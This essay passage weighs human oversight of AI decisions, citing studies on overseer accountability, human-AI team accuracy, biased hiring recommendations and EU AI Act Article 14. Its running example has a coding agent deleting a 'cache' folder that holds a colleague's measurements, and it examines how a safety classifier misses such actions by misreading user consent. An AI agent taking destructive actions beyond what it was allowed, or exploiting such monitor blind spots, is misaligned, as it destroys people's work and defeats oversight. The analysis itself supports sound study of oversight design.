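Defenders of individual oversight often start by arguing that someone should be accountable for a decision that harms people. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested when overseers feel accountable. They had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each, an AI system greyed out actions it classified as unsafe, leaving the participant with six, four, two or one to choose from. The right action was always available in the first nine emergencies, but every action in the last one led to a crash.

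Participants with only one possible action made better decisions than the others and felt less responsible for the crash. Those with two actions felt as responsible as those with six, but did not make better decisions. The participants who felt less responsible did not hold the system's developer more responsible, so some of the responsibility seems to have been left unassigned.

This is awkward for anyone who wants oversight to provide both safety and accountability. However, the AI system was perfect by design, so a person could only make things worse by disagreeing with it. Feeling responsible is also different from being responsible or careful.

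People's knowledge of context is a stronger reason to keep them as reviewers. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare workers who screened calls about possible abuse saw a computer-generated risk score for each family, and a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, although nobody had told them about the fault. The workers had heard the caller and had other information about the families. Because their decisions affected real families, the study is better evidence than most laboratory studies that people can catch a system's errors when they have information that the system lacks.

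The classifier's mistakes support the same conclusion. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The user knows best what they meant, so a short question at that moment would provide information that no classifier has.

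Both people and automated checks can share a system's errors. If the agent and the classifier learned from similar material, both may assume that a folder called "cache" is disposable, as many developers would. Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier stops the agent from passing on its reasoning, but doesn't remove an assumption they already share. The colleague who put the measurements in the folder is the one with independent judgment, but the agent never asks them.

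Finally, people affected by a decision need someone who can change it. European data protection law gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the outcome. This is a good reason to have someone available with the authority to reverse a loan refusal, but it doesn't justify having a person check every loan, because applicants may not want their appeal heard by an official who has already approved a thousand recommendations.

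### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose four conditions an overseer must meet for oversight to reduce risk.

- **Causal power** is the ability to make a relevant difference. The developer has it, because refusing the deletion keeps the folder. Someone with a stop button that doesn't work has only a "pseudo-option".
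- **Epistemic access** is knowing enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would prevent it. The developer lacks this, since nothing on the screen mentions the measurements.
- **Self-control** is being able to decide on an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive. If a job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the person doing it does not meet this condition.
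- **Fitting intentions** means wanting to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. A deadline, or a bonus for finishing quickly, can interfere with it.

On their account, the first three together make someone morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a responsible person who also has the right intentions. We can use this to test Elish's complaint. A developer who had no way of knowing about the measurements was not responsible for losing them, even if the log records that the developer pressed yes. The company may have been responsible, because it could have displayed the folder's contents.

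As a theory of when oversight succeeds, this is close to a truism, since someone who knows about a danger, knows how to avert it, and is able and willing to do so normally will. It would be more useful to know how much of each condition a particular job requires, but Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave that open. They do point out that some remedies could backfire. For instance, overseers who must write a report each time they override a system may become more attentive, or they may stop overriding it.

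*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects the conditions to job design, for example linking self-control to stimulating work and autonomy. It concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Its fourth paragraph lists five things the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The last column of the table follows Sterz and colleagues' reading.

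| What the overseer must be able to do | Stage | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Attention and comprehension | Epistemic access |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Attention and intentions | Epistemic access, self-control |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Comprehension | Epistemic access |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | Action | Causal power, self-control |
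| (e) Intervene, or stop the system safely | Action | Causal power, self-control |

The list in Article 14 covers comprehension and action fairly well, but attention much less. An overseer must be able to monitor the system, yet the article sets no limit on how long one person may watch or how many outputs they may review. It also does not expressly require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. It relies on awareness to counter automation bias, although Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple instructions to be careful do not prevent this bias.

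Sterz and colleagues have other criticisms of the Act. Its requirement for a stop button is concrete, but its requirement that overseers understand the system's limits is vague. It names automation bias but not the many other psychological problems that overseers have, and it leaves out the system's inputs, which an overseer may need to understand as well as its outputs. It hardly mentions intentions, although its fines give organisations a reason to take the duty seriously. Above all, the Act does not define "effective", so courts and the bodies that write technical standards will have to.

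Other provisions partly follow the institutional approach. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

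None of this applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July. The new date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, education, credit and law enforcement, is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The delay gives the standards bodies time to finish their work. Even then, the developer's coding agent would probably fall outside Article 14, because the Act does not class repairing a program as a high-risk use in itself.

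### Whether people and AI do better together

Laws like this are based on the assumption that a person and a system will decide better together than the system would alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested that assumption in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

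On average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (effect size −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). They did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.64. So AI usually helped people, but when the AI was better alone, adding a person usually made the results worse.

| Comparison with the better of the two alone | Effect size |
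|---|---|
| All results | −0.23 |
| Tasks that involved making a decision | −0.27 |
| Tasks that involved creating something | +0.19 |
| People were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than people | −0.54 |

The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, since only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks. The contrast between the last two rows is more reliable. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer. Adding an explanation or a confidence score made no significant difference.

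If that pattern holds for newer systems, routine human review of AI decisions will do harm more often as AI becomes better than people at more tasks. A trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) is consistent with this. Fifty doctors worked through written diagnostic cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, hardly more than the 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. However, the researchers had prompted GPT-4 carefully, while the doctors had no training in how to use it.

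But these studies mostly count every mistake equally, and overseers are there to prevent the serious ones. A reviewer who overrides many sound outputs but stops a disastrous one can still do more good than harm, even though average accuracy falls. The meta-analysis is therefore strong evidence against adding a person to improve average accuracy, but much weaker evidence against keeping one to prevent disasters.

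How the work is divided also matters. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, an AI system assessed the risk in each scan. Scans with the highest risk went to two radiologists and most of the rest went to one, whereas in ordinary practice two read every scan. In results published in 2025, this approach found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, with almost the same rate of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. The radiologists also saw the system's marks on the scans, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the division of labour. The trial supports giving people less routine work and more of the difficult cases, but not removing them altogether, because at least one radiologist still read every scan.

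### Whether reviewers correct biased recommendations

Human oversight, which policymakers often hope will catch discrimination, did not prevent it in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The 1,400 participants, all professionals in Italy and Germany, made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some used a system that discriminated and others used one designed to be fair. Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues reported in 2024 that the professionals were equally likely to follow either one. The fair system led to decisions with less gender bias, although the professionals' own prejudices still influenced their choices. In interviews afterwards, professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to overrule the system.

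In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Kyra Wilson and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose job candidates. Without AI, or with an unbiased system, participants picked candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, its recommendations led participants to favour that group too, in up to 90% of cases.

Discrimination is often visible only as a pattern across many decisions, so a reviewer who sees one well-qualified candidate recommended over another may have no way to detect it. It would therefore be unfair to blame all of this on carelessness. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the reviewer lacks epistemic access, and neither more attention nor a better explanation of the single case would provide it. Someone who compares a thousand recommendations can find the pattern with simple statistics. Green's case for moving the duty to institutions is very strong for this kind of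 error.

The child-welfare workers succeeded where these reviewers failed because the errors they had to catch were of a different kind. A wrong score conflicted with facts about one family, and the workers had those facts in front of them.

### Errors that overlap

So whether to keep a person alongside an automated check depends less on which is more accurate than on whether they miss the same things. Let *m* be the share of harmful actions that the check misses, and *r* the share of those misses that a person would catch. Adding the person then stops a further

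*m* × *r*

of all harmful actions. Suppose the check misses 11%. A reviewer who catches 80% of harmful actions overall but only 5% of the ones that the check misses adds about half a percentage point. One who catches just 30% overall but 60% of the check's misses adds 6.6 points. The second reviewer would look much worse in an ordinary test and be worth twelve times as much.

Anthropic's testers resembled neither of them. They caught only 6 of the classifier's misses, whereas people whose mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's would have caught about 16. Those who want to keep individual overseers have to show a much higher *r* than the testers had, among people doing their own work, and without so many needless refusals that they do more harm than good.

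Those who favour automation need to show more than that their check works better than a tired person. Anthropic could randomly assign willing users to auto mode or manual approval on their own projects, then count both the serious harm and the work lost to needless blocks. It would also need evidence for its exception, since recommending that people review high-stakes changes themselves protects nobody if they approve those changes as readily as routine ones. Wu and colleagues' survey gives some cause for concern, because developers of safety-critical systems reported reviewing most kinds of action less closely.

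Green's proposal also needs testing. If it works, agencies that have to justify their algorithms publicly will reject or repair more of the bad ones than agencies that only appoint an overseer, and the people affected will face fewer wrong decisions as a result.

The tester study could not have revealed a person's greatest advantage over the classifier, which is knowledge of the project. The testers knew nothing about the project that the classifier didn't, and anyone who read the planted command could see that it was dangerous. A fairer trial would use developers' own projects and include commands like `rm -rf data/cache`, which look harmless unless the developer knows what a colleague keeps there.
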